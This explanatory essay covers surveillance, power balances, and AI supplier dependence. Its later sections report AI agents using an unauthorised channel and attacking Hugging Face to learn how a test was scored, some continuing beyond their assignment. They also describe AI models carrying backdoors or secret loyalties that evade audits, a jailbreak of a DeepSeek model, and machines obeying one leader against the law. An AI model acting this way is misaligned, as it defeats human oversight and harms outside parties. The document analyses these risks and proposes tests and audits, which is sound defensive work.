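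Brin concedes that police agencies and the rich will always have an advantage in hiding cameras and in finding hidden ones. They have the same advantage in analysing footage, because a resident of the second city can watch only one or two feeds at a time, while a police department with enough computing power can search all of them at once. Brin also wants accountability that people can enforce even against the most powerful, but his parable takes for granted that somebody will discipline the officer if thousands watch her hit the shoplifter.

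### Schneier's objection

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, replied that equal information does not make up for unequal power. A police officer who demands someone's identification can use it to search databases, open a record or put the person on a watch list. The person can ask for the officer's identification in return, but can do very little with it.

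Schneier suggests thinking of existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth. Suppose a person with power p who knows an amount I about someone else gets a value of I^p from that information. Suppose also that the officer has a p of 2 and the citizen a p of 1.

| Who discloses | Worth to the officer | Worth to the citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows 2 units about the other | 4 | 2 |
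| Both open up, and each knows 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Only the officer opens up | 4 | 10 |

Equal disclosure widens the gap from 2 to 90, and disclosure by the officer alone reverses it. Schneier meant the exponent as a metaphor and nobody has measured it, but the example matches his recommendations. He wants cameras on police officers and in the offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and opposes warrantless surveillance of the general public.

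In *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin answers that citizens can increase their power by setting elites against one another, such as regulators against companies, and by pooling their influence in campaigning organisations. He also distrusts openness that applies only to the powerful, because someone has to decide who counts as powerful, and elites would write the exceptions to suit themselves. He challenges his critics to name one time in history when elites let anyone stop them from watching others.

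The secret ballot offers a fairly good answer, which is to keep citizens' votes private and their representatives' votes public. Until 1872, British landlords and candidates could see how each elector voted. Parliament then made the ballot secret, while its own members went on voting in public. Bandeira's model of legislatures supports this openness for representatives, because in the model citizens need to see how their representatives vote. The rule works because it depends on a person's office, so nobody has to judge who is powerful. It would be easy to apply to a police officer on duty or an official awarding a contract, but much harder to apply to a company whose cameras cover half a city.

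### A police stop that both people record

Suppose a police officer and a driver both film a traffic stop. The officer's department can match the driver's face and number plate to earlier records and use the footage against her in court. The driver has proof of what the officer did, but she can't suspend him, charge him or search his past. Her recording is useful only if someone with power over the officer acts on it.

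Schneier's own example shows how much a recording can do when lawyers, courts and prosecutors act on it. In 2005 New York police arrested 17-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting that a surveillance camera had captured. A detective swore he had never questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. After his lawyers produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of fifteen and charged the detective with perjury. Crespo had a lawyer, a court that accepted the evidence and a prosecutor's office willing to charge a detective. Without them, a detective who found the player could have kept it.

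The same film can also lead to different results in different courts. In March 1991 a bystander filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, a driver they had chased. A state jury acquitted the four accused officers of nearly every charge. Federal prosecutors then brought their own case, and in 1993 a federal jury convicted two of the four. The second case was possible because the federal government, with its own prosecutors and courts, also had authority over the officers.

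Brin writes that American judges throw out arrests of people who film the police "every time". That is hard to verify, though courts have often protected people who film. Boston police arrested Simon Glik in 2007 for filming an arrest with his phone. The charges failed, a federal appeals court upheld his right to film, and the city later paid him $170,000. This supports Brin's view that citizens can hold police to account, but only where judges can already overrule the police.

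Publicity also fails when each victim loses too little to act. Peter McCluskey, in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, cites campaign contributions that reward politicians for limiting sugar imports. Suppose such a limit costs each of 100 million households $10 a year and brings 1,000 growers $1 million each. Everyone could read the details in a newspaper, but hardly anyone would change their vote over $10.

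### Why two watchers do not cancel each other out

Spreading surveillance capacity among more holders can increase the total amount of surveillance without limiting anyone's power. If two agencies keep files on the same citizen, neither protects her from the other, whereas two armies of equal strength can stop each other. A third agency that also watches her leaves her worse off, unless it watches the other two as well and will act on what it sees.

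On his *transparency page*, David Brin asks whether what a government knows about people matters more than what it might do to them. The question also counts against his own proposal, because a government can arrest a citizen whose movements it knows, while a citizen who knows a minister's movements needs a court, an election or a crowd to act on that knowledge.

Data also moves between holders more easily than weapons do. Copying a rival's database leaves the original in place, so the rival may never find out, whereas a rival whose drones are captured loses them and knows it. Suppose a country keeps its health records and police records in separate ministries to limit what either can learn. A single sale, theft or secret order that gives the police the health records ends the separation permanently, because there is no way to make the police forget what they have learned.

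Surveillance of organisers also weakens the coordination that the groups in Weingast's game depend on. In the earlier example of three groups that can win only together, suppose fear of surveillance lowers each group's chance of turning up from 90 to 70 per cent. Their chance of winning then falls from about 73 to 34 per cent, although none of them has lost any force.

Citizens who watch a ruler can't disrupt him the way he can disrupt them by watching, because he already has a chain of command and can give orders in private. His opponents often have to find each other first, which requires messages and meetings that strangers can join.

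### What surveillance did to protest in China

The strongest statistical evidence on AI surveillance and protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 with almost three million government contracts. It identifies 28,023 contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. One of these, in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

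Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest leads to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit between a county and a province) was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher. By their summary figures, about 18 more incidents were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before unrest began, so officials seem to have been reacting to it. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 when they used only the unrest that local weather helped predict.

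Beraja and colleagues then tested whether facial-recognition AI reduces unrest. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would mislead. The researchers instead looked at how prefectures responded to weather that usually brings unrest. The same weather led to less unrest where security agencies already had more of the technology. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools showed no such effect, which makes it less likely that richer or more modern places were simply calmer.

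The unrest data come from news reports and include demands and threats as well as protests, which made up only about a quarter of the total. Unrest that depends on the weather may also be the easiest kind to prevent. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main source of China's political stability. But they found that agencies with more AI later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, so some Chinese police forces already need fewer officers on the street who might refuse an order.

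A government that buys tools of control can also strengthen its own suppliers. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of almost half, many of them for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export tripled.

### What people lose without protesting

An earlier generation of Chinese surveillance offers evidence on what governments do with better information. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, considers a dictator who cannot tell his most determined opponents from people with milder complaints. He funds clinics, schools and pensions so that few people with milder complaints will follow the determined opponents. Once he can identify those opponents, arresting them costs less than providing these benefits to everyone.

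Xu tests this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that was introduced in different places at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing to deliver a petition, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them. Counties in the roughly 40 prefectures that finished this phase by 2005 afterwards spent 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more on public security than other counties. Xu treats these two figures, which come from different statistical methods, as lower and upper bounds.

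The second phase added street cameras in 660 counties and districts, in waves that took effect in 2008, 2010 and 2012. On average, each of these places detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others. The average for all counties was 0.13, so Xu describes the number as almost doubling. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Police may have arrested most of the active dissidents by then, or dissidents may have learned to hide, but the data are not enough to tell which.

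The results for welfare support the theory more directly. After the first phase, counties with completed systems spent about 29 million yuan more on security and about 31 million less on welfare, relative to the others. Their welfare spending still grew, but more slowly. Citizens who never planned a protest received less than they otherwise would have, because the government had less need to keep them content.

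Most of the Golden Shield predates modern AI, and Xu's list of prisoners depends on cases that human rights groups managed to record. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, because they check themselves and each other, but that the effect weakens as people get used to the cameras and revise their view of the risk. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, use two survey experiments with over 2,000 respondents to study how people react once they know that the state wants to control them. They treat that reaction as a weighing of risks against benefits, which also depends on how intrusive the surveillance is.

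### The arithmetic of finding organisers

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that false alarms force a ruler to choose between missing opponents and harming innocent people. The lower he sets the threshold for suspicion, the more opponents he catches and the more innocent people he harms.

Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are organising resistance. A detector flags 99 per cent of organisers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so only about one in a hundred of the people flagged is an organiser. The table uses invented figures to compare this with other ways of searching.

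| Method | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Organisers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen everyone once | 990 | 99,990 | 10 |
| Screen everyone with a stricter threshold (60% and 0.01%) | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Screen everyone, then screen those flagged with a second, independent test | 980 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Screen only 2,000 contacts of known organisers, 200 of whom are organisers | 198 | 18 | 802 |

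The second row shows the ruler's dilemma, since sparing about 99,000 innocent people lets 390 more organisers escape. The third row avoids most of this dilemma by adding a second test that makes different mistakes. It removes nearly all the false alarms but also clears ten organisers. Language models can run such a test cheaply, because they can read a flagged person's messages in detail. But the two tests have to be independent. If both use the same joke about the president as evidence, both may misclassify the person who made it.

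Human checking is also a small obstacle if the government screens people only once. At half an hour per person, 25 officers would need about a year to check everyone flagged. If the government repeated the screening every week, it would need about 1,300 officers, and the bottleneck that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe would become real.

Their two other objections are harder to answer with better software. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, so last month's data become a poor guide. Local officials also alter the data, hiding incidents if their superiors want calm and inventing threats if their superiors want vigilance. A ruler can therefore have detailed figures and still know little about what people think.

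China's surveillance system failed to prevent the protests of November 2022. People in many cities were already angry about the same pandemic lockdowns, so identifying organisers would have helped the police less than usual. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words for a filter to find. On 7 December the government lifted most of the restrictions. It also detained some of the protesters, and surveillance may still have helped it punish people afterwards.

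### When a ruler can live with the errors

In the first row of the table, the ruler flags about 101 innocent people for every organiser. He will act on the flags if he gains more from stopping one organiser than he loses by acting against 101 innocent people. Imprisoning everyone flagged would hurt him a great deal, because he would need cells and guards, lose the prisoners' work and anger 100,000 families, but he could cancel their train tickets on the day of a demonstration and lose almost nothing.

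The errors also matter less if the ruler wants to control a whole group. Tokson describes checkpoints in Xinjiang that track Uyghurs, a persecuted Turkic minority, and cameras elsewhere in China that raise an alarm when software classifies a face as Uyghur. A government that treats everyone in a group as a suspect does not need to know which members are organising. Tokson also warns, about American policing, that constant monitoring can turn up a minor offence by almost anyone. An official can then choose a target and find a lawful reason for the arrest afterwards.

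Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that false alarms teach people that obedience does not keep them safe. With these numbers, however, obedience still helps a great deal, because joining the organisers raises a person's chance of being flagged from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. People learn the lesson Anastasopoulos and Lian describe through repeated screening. If the government screens everyone monthly and the errors fall on different people each time, about 11 per cent of innocent people, or more than a million, will be flagged at least once within a year.

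A ruler has to care about false alarms only while he needs the people they affect as workers, taxpayers or voters. When automation means he no longer needs them, false alarms protect them least, and people have most reason to fear this kind of ruler.

### When citizens do the watching

The same arithmetic favours citizens who watch officials. Governments sign a limited number of contracts, many countries publish them, and corruption is much more common among contracts than organised resistance is in a population. If 500 of 10,000 contracts were rigged, the detector from the earlier example would flag 495 of them and only 95 honest ones. False alarms also do less harm here, because they take up volunteers' time rather than sending people to prison.

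Ukraine has tried something close to this. Since 2016 its public bodies have had to make most of their larger purchases through ProZorro, an online system that publishes the bids. The Ukrainian branch of the anti-corruption group Transparency International runs a companion service, Dozorro, where civic groups look for rigged tenders. In 2018 Dozorro added software trained on experts' judgements of several thousand tenders. The software can only flag suspicious tenders. It is then up to the buyer to cancel them, or to auditors, prosecutors or a court to step in.

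In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament removed the independence of two bodies that could act on such findings, the national anti-corruption bureau and its specialised prosecutors. Thousands of people protested despite the war, and the European Union, whose money Ukraine needed, objected. Parliament restored the two bodies' independence within ten days. During that time, the people who monitored tender data had lost their most important allies, even though the data had not changed.

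Monitoring also depends on what the government publishes. In January 2023 a Ukrainian journalist revealed that the defence ministry was paying 17 hryvnias for an egg, more than twice the price in shops. A deputy minister resigned. The journalist had worked from an unpublished contract, which software searching open tenders could not have found. Governments are likely to keep their purchases of military and surveillance AI secret too, but a balance of power would depend on outsiders knowing about them.

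In Brazil, volunteers built a program called Rosie that checks the expense claims of members of the lower house and publishes the suspicious ones. Some members repaid money. But the volunteers can only embarrass members, not force them to repay, because the chamber's own administration decides what to do about the remaining claims.

### Data that governments buy

American agencies can buy a great deal of surveillance capacity. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar records collected from apps and advertisers, and several agencies concluded that they could buy these without a warrant. A report that the director of national intelligence declassified in 2023 confirmed that intelligence agencies buy such data and that it is sensitive.

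Until recently, agencies struggled to use all the data they collected. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls that after Edward Snowden exposed the National Security Agency's mass data collection, the agency, which had spent billions of dollars, could point to little beyond uncovering one donation of $8,500 to a Somali militant group. He argues that language models have removed that limit, because they can combine and read the data as it arrives.

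Ball imagines a protest movement whose organisers post under false names. Federal agencies match the accounts to bulk data they have legally bought, which may link an account to a home address if its owner once used it to log in to a delivery service. AI-run personas with months of ordinary posts behind them join the movement's private chats. The police know the plans before the protest starts. Ball does not claim that any agency has done all of this, only that the necessary tools exist and are widely used. Even a rumour of such personas could harm a coalition, because members would stop trusting newcomers.

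When an agency buys people's data, no one has to tell them, so they have little chance to object. An AI firm might refuse to analyse the data, but the agency would already have it and could look for another firm. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies had broken privacy rules when they bought and used location data. An inspector general can publish findings and make recommendations but cannot punish anyone. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

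Commercial data can expose the powerful too, as Brin would expect. In 2019 reporters at the *New York Times* obtained a leaked file of location records from 12 million phones and tracked a device that seemed to belong to one of the president's bodyguards. After a gunman killed a federal judge's son at her home, federal judges asked for protection, and in 2022 Congress gave them the right to have their home addresses and similar details removed from data brokers' files. Most other Americans have no such right under federal law.

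## Why separately held AI systems may not be independent

Two agencies that buy location data and ought to watch each other may use analysis software from the same firm. Armed drones raise the same problem, because an agency can own its drones and employ the officers who command them but still depend on an outside company to keep them flying. Dividing ownership among agencies therefore doesn't ensure a balance of power in a crisis, when a unit can help check the others only if it works, obeys its own commander and takes part.

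Failure of the third condition alone can undo a balance of power that exists on paper. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's coup study with two colleagues, suggests that 10 per cent of a country's forces could be enough for a coup if they were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing. He agrees with his interviewer that two thirds of an army ought to beat one third, but only if the two thirds know they are all on the same side, since soldiers tend to join whoever seems to be winning. If most machines are programmed, as a precaution, to do nothing during a constitutional dispute, they will not stop the few that act for a plotter.

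### Three agencies and two suppliers

Suppose a country's army, border force and national police each have 10 units of force. In each agency, 4 units are people with ordinary equipment and 6 are machines that need an outside supplier's AI models. The army and the border force use one supplier, and the police use another. The table shows what happens if the police try to seize power and the other two resist together. The calculation uses the ratio form of the contest function with a decisiveness of 3.

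| What the shared supplier does | Police | Army and border force | Police chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the service running | 10 | 20 | 11% |
| Switches it off | 10 | 8 | 66% |
| Switches it off, but older software restores half the machines' strength | 10 | 14 | 27% |
| Turns the machines over to the police | 22 | 8 | 95% |

The balance can survive more dependence on the supplier if the supplier only switches the machines off than if the machines change sides. If they are switched off, the police gain the advantage once more than half of each agency's strength depends on the supplier. If they change sides, the police gain all the strength the others lose, so the two sides are level at 15 each when only a quarter of each agency's strength depends on the supplier.

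The supplier controls 12 of the country's 30 units. If it tried to take over alone against the other 18, it would win only 23 per cent of the time. But it can decide which agency rules, and it may only have to warn the army what would happen if the army resisted. If it supplied all three agencies, it would control 18 of the 30 units and win 77 per cent of the time without employing any soldiers.

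Switching off all three agencies' AI systems at once would do less damage to the balance between them. Each agency would have 4 units left, so one that attacked the other two would still face twice its own strength. The country would be much weaker against a foreign army, but no agency would have become stronger relative to the others.

### Machines that answer to one person

Dividing force among several suppliers can also fail when every supplier delivers what it promised. Forethought describes how a government could end up with singularly loyal machines, which obey one person or small group even against the law, without planning a coup. In this scenario, the government hurriedly buys combat robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Davidson adds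 that current American law might allow an army to program its robots simply to follow the commander in chief.

If the machines in all three agencies contained that rule, the president would directly command 18 of the 30 units, whatever the agency heads thought. The organisation chart would still show three separate forces. However, singular loyalty is an open feature of the system, so inspectors can discover it in advance by reading the rules the developer trained the system to follow, and a legislature can refuse to pay for the system. Forethought expects such scrutiny to be weakest in a war or an emergency, when governments are also most likely to buy quickly.

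An AI system has a secret loyalty when it covertly serves someone other than its apparent operator. If the army, the police and the border force each believe they have 10 units, they may form a coalition, and even start a fight, relying on machines that in effect belong to someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI developer, though it also considers officials, senior employees and foreign governments.

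Developers already use AI to help build new AI, so a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the systems it helps build. An army that thoroughly inspects its robots before buying them might therefore be doing so years after someone planted the loyalty in an earlier system.

AI systems that only give advice are also a concern. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers throughout a military rely on the same AI system for advice, and plotters break into it and use it to tell all the officers at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The officers are human, and any of them could refuse to cooperate. But each has received the same false report about what the others will do, so they are like Weingast's merchants and farmers when each group expects the other to stay at home.

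### What researchers have demonstrated

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish basic backdoors, where a particular trigger sets off harmful behaviour, from sophisticated loyalties, where a model pursues someone's interests in many different situations. They consider basic backdoors already feasible and sophisticated loyalties beyond current models. They cite a real case of tampering from 2025, in which a security researcher working alone and outside DeepSeek got one of the company's models to let users bypass its safety rules.

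Researchers have also built limited secret loyalties into AI models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports working examples in open-weight models that audits of the models' outputs failed to detect. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises that paper, describes an experiment with models that favoured someone only under specific conditions. Questioning these models directly never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what form it took.

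The closest case in a commercial product is weaker evidence. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Users had not been told that this widely used system gave his opinions special weight. xAI called the behavior unintended, and there is no evidence that anyone planted it.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* is more optimistic about detection and judges that audits of outputs could probably catch a secret loyalty today. The disagreement may partly be about how narrow the loyalty is. A loyalty that appears only in rare conditions is harder for auditors to find, but it would also be less useful in a coup, where events rarely go as planned.

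The rest is conjecture, since no public evidence shows a broad secret loyalty surviving a full inspection of the model and its training data, passing from model to model over several generations, or existing in a deployed weapon. In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put such a loyalty into a prominent system undetected. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* forecasts a serious risk within a few years, based mainly on the prediction that AI systems will take over AI research.

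### What else the holders share

Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, complains that the same firm trains a frontier model, owns the infrastructure it runs on, and can change the terms of use on its own. This describes Google better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power. But customers of a developer that rents also depend on the company it rents from. Stanger mentions a laboratory that has committed to buying $250 billion of services from a single cloud provider.

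Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received just over 60 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, by industry estimates. Providers sometimes cut off security agencies. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere by then, but an agency that lost its provider on the night of a coup would not have weeks to move.

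Chip production is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run advanced models. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, including those that Google and Amazon design to compete with Nvidia's. TSMC depends on a Dutch company, ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. But a chip already in a data centre keeps working if its owner has a dispute with the manufacturer, unless it contains a remote off switch, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have none. Control over chips mostly determines which actors can grow over several years, while a cloud provider can change the balance between them within an hour.

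Software updates can act just as fast, and they reach organisations that have nothing else in common. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. In 2020 hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to network software from SolarWinds. Around 18,000 customers installed it, including several federal departments. Two rival agencies could use different AI models and still run the same security or network software.

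Separately held AI systems could also share flaws that nobody planted. Forethought warns that if AI systems from one developer design most of a country's military software in a rush, they may reuse the same code so often that a few vulnerabilities expose most of that software to attack. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant in 2028 that Chinese intelligence has subverted. For nine months it introduces weaknesses into the software of banks, defence contractors and government agencies before anyone finds out. A government that checked only who made its weapons would miss this kind of dependency.

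One shared component can cancel most of the benefit of having several suppliers. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a crisis, independently of the others. All three would fail together in one crisis in a thousand. If all three also depend on the same cloud provider, and it fails in 2 per cent of crises, they would all stop working in about one crisis in fifty.

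The auditors may depend on the developer as well. To check a very capable system, they need tools that can follow what it does, and the developer with the strongest models may be the only one that has them. If an agency uses one of its supplier's models to audit another, it learns very little about whether it can trust the supplier. Forethought also worries that auditors see less of the training data and the model's internal workings than the developer does.

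### Who controls a holder's systems

An agency that uses a model over the internet has very little control over it, because the supplier can withdraw or replace the model overnight. If the agency keeps a copy on its own computers, the supplier can no longer switch it off, but any secret loyalty remains in the copy, and the supplier can withhold repairs. Stanger similarly argues that running an AI agent on a personal computer does not give the owner control as long as the vendor writes the permissions and can revise them.

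Banerjee and Aarne report that the US Department of Defense went from 254 AI contracts to 657 in the year to August 2023, while their potential value rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion. We can infer little from this growth about whether the systems are independent, because hundreds of contractors could all be building on the same three or four models.

A system may also be outside the control of both its holder and its supplier. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It had set up the AI agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined an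 attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Their written reasoning suggests that they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions that no human directed. Some agents carried on with the attack after noting that it probably went beyond their assignment. One agent that started later than many others gave out hundreds of assignments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several earlier signs. An internal team had seen some of the unauthorised messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp the messages' significance.

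The agents came from two different models and had separate tasks and computers, but they still worked together. Both models belonged to OpenAI, however, so the incident does not show that agents from rival developers, working for rival agencies, would cooperate. The cooperation was also imperfect, since some agents ignored others' requests to pause. OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity. The outside investigation was limited because OpenAI chose which dates it covered and the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the records. They could not rule out that the model had misled them.

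### What restores some independence

Buying from several developers is the most obvious remedy. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secret loyalty exists only where someone has planted it, so models from rival laboratories are unlikely to serve the same person. A government could give them the same tasks and investigate where their answers differ. This fails if one actor has compromised every laboratory, or if one developer gets so far ahead that no other developer's models can check the work of its models. The essay considers such a lead more likely than not. It also warns that if AI systems develop goals their developers never intended, models from every laboratory may do so for the same reasons, and comparing them would reveal little.

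Suppose the border force in the example changes to a third supplier. If the army's supplier switches off the army's machines, the police face 14 units and win 27 per cent of the time instead of 66. But if the army's machines join the police, the police have 16 units against 14 and win 60 per cent of the time. An extra supplier therefore protects well against a switch-off but much less well against secret loyalty, at least while machines make up more than half of each force. It also gives a plotter one more company to infiltrate. If each supplier has an independent 10 per cent chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises from 19 to 27 per cent, although each betrayal would affect fewer machines.

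Better audits would help find secret loyalties, which can remain even when there are more suppliers. Forethought wants independent auditors to see the model's internals, its training data, the code that trained it and the record of who changed that code. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments get their testing tools from someone other than the developer being tested. Auditors would have a rough idea of whom to look for. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that about 25 people would be most important to check, mostly senior officials and company executives, and that including every insider with access to the training systems would add perhaps 500 to 2,000 more. Finding one secret loyalty could also reveal who planted it, and developers could then revoke that person's access.

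Human approval restores independence only if the person approving has time to think and a separate source of information. An officer who receives 600 requests an hour has six seconds for each. If the system that proposes a target also writes the summary the officer reads, a disloyal system can get almost anything approved. Approval is a much stronger safeguard for rare decisions, such as sending armed machines into the capital, because several people can phone colleagues there and ask what is happening.

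### How to find out before a crisis

The simplest test would be a switch-off drill, in which the agency disconnects a supplier without warning its own units and measures how much of its force still works after an hour, a day and a week. This would replace the invented figure of 6 units in 10 with a measured one. Disconnecting cloud providers and update services one at a time would also uncover undocumented shared dependencies.

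Testing for singular loyalty requires an exercise with conflicting orders. The head of state's office orders the machines to surround a mock parliament, a court forbids it, and observers record whose order the machines follow. The exercise should also include a second agency that must defend the parliament, because machines that only refuse the unlawful order would leave the attackers unopposed.

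To test whether secret loyalties can be detected, one team can give a model a hidden aim and ask other teams to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this in 2025. Three of four teams found the aim, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data. Banerjee and Aarne propose larger tests, in which intelligence agencies test the security of AI developers' infrastructure while private security firms try to corrupt frontier models.

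A disloyal system might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, so passing the last two tests would be only weak evidence of loyalty. The switch-off drill doesn't have this problem, because machines that need a missing service stop working regardless of their loyalty. Each agency would want to keep its results secret, because a rival could use them to choose where to strike. But the other agencies can't rely on its help unless they know how much of its force would survive. A joint team could watch the drills and announce only whether each agency had kept an agreed share of its strength, such as the half that the army and the border force need in the example.

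## Whether AI firms and governments can check each other

A developer that can switch off an army's machines could use that power to stop a government from breaking the law. The government can use police, courts and money to restrain the developer. If both threats worked, firms and governments could limit each other without anyone creating a new armed force. The best evidence so far comes from a 2026 dispute between Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

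### What each side can do to the other

A firm's only power is to withhold things, such as a contract, an answer or an update. A government can withhold things too, mainly money and permits, but it can also give orders and send people to enforce them. The times in the table are rough.

| Power | How soon it takes effect | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm refuses a contract term | At once | A competitor accepts the term |
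| The firm trains its model to refuse a use | Before the dispute starts | The government retrains its copy or buys another model |
| The firm switches off a model it hosts | Minutes | The government has its own copy, or forces the firm to restore the service |
| The government cancels its contracts | Days | The firm has enough other customers |
| The government bars its contractors from using the firm's products | Weeks | A court overturns the order |
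| The government orders the firm to supply a model | Weeks | A court overturns the order, or the staff refuse |
| The government seizes the data centres | Hours | The staff refuse to run them, or someone else with force intervenes |

As long as a government obeys its own courts, it and an AI firm are fairly well matched, because the firm can challenge each government action in court and keep selling to other customers in the meantime. An open confrontation favours the government. The firm might switch off a model within minutes, but its executives live in the country and the police could arrest them the same day. Its engineers could refuse to run a seized data centre, but the government might need only a few dozen who are willing.

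The British East India Company had its own army of about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army, but it still lost to the state in the end. Gautam Mukunda describes this in a Bloomberg column, which Investor.bg published in Bulgarian as *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*. Britain nationalised the company after the Indian uprising of 1857 and took over its territory and troops, but by then the company had been ruling and plundering much of India for more than a century.

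### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Claude was already running on classified systems, and US forces reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report relayed in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

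In February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to drop both limits. He threatened that if it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private production. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since they treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

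On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it had six months to replace it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) recounts that on 3 March Hegseth formally barred Anthropic's products from the supply chain for Pentagon contracts. This let the Pentagon require its other contractors to keep Claude out of their work for it. Until then it had normally reserved such bans for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

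The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, and objected to a private company having any say in military operations. Anthropic is unelected, whereas voters can remove a government and Congress can change the laws that bind its army. A commander could also lose soldiers if software refused an instruction during an operation. Anthropic answered that current models are too unreliable to fire weapons by themselves, and that the law has not kept up with what AI can do with personal data. The second point is strong because several American agencies already buy location records without a warrant, so "all lawful purposes" could include much of what most people would call mass surveillance.

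Anthropic and the Pentagon also describe the limits differently. CNBC's account of the failed talks, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats, mentions only surveillance and autonomous weapons. But in November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If Michael is right, the restrictions affected far more of the military's ordinary work than Anthropic has described.

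### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the two laws differ. FASCSA is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
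| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Position in early December | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation is in force |

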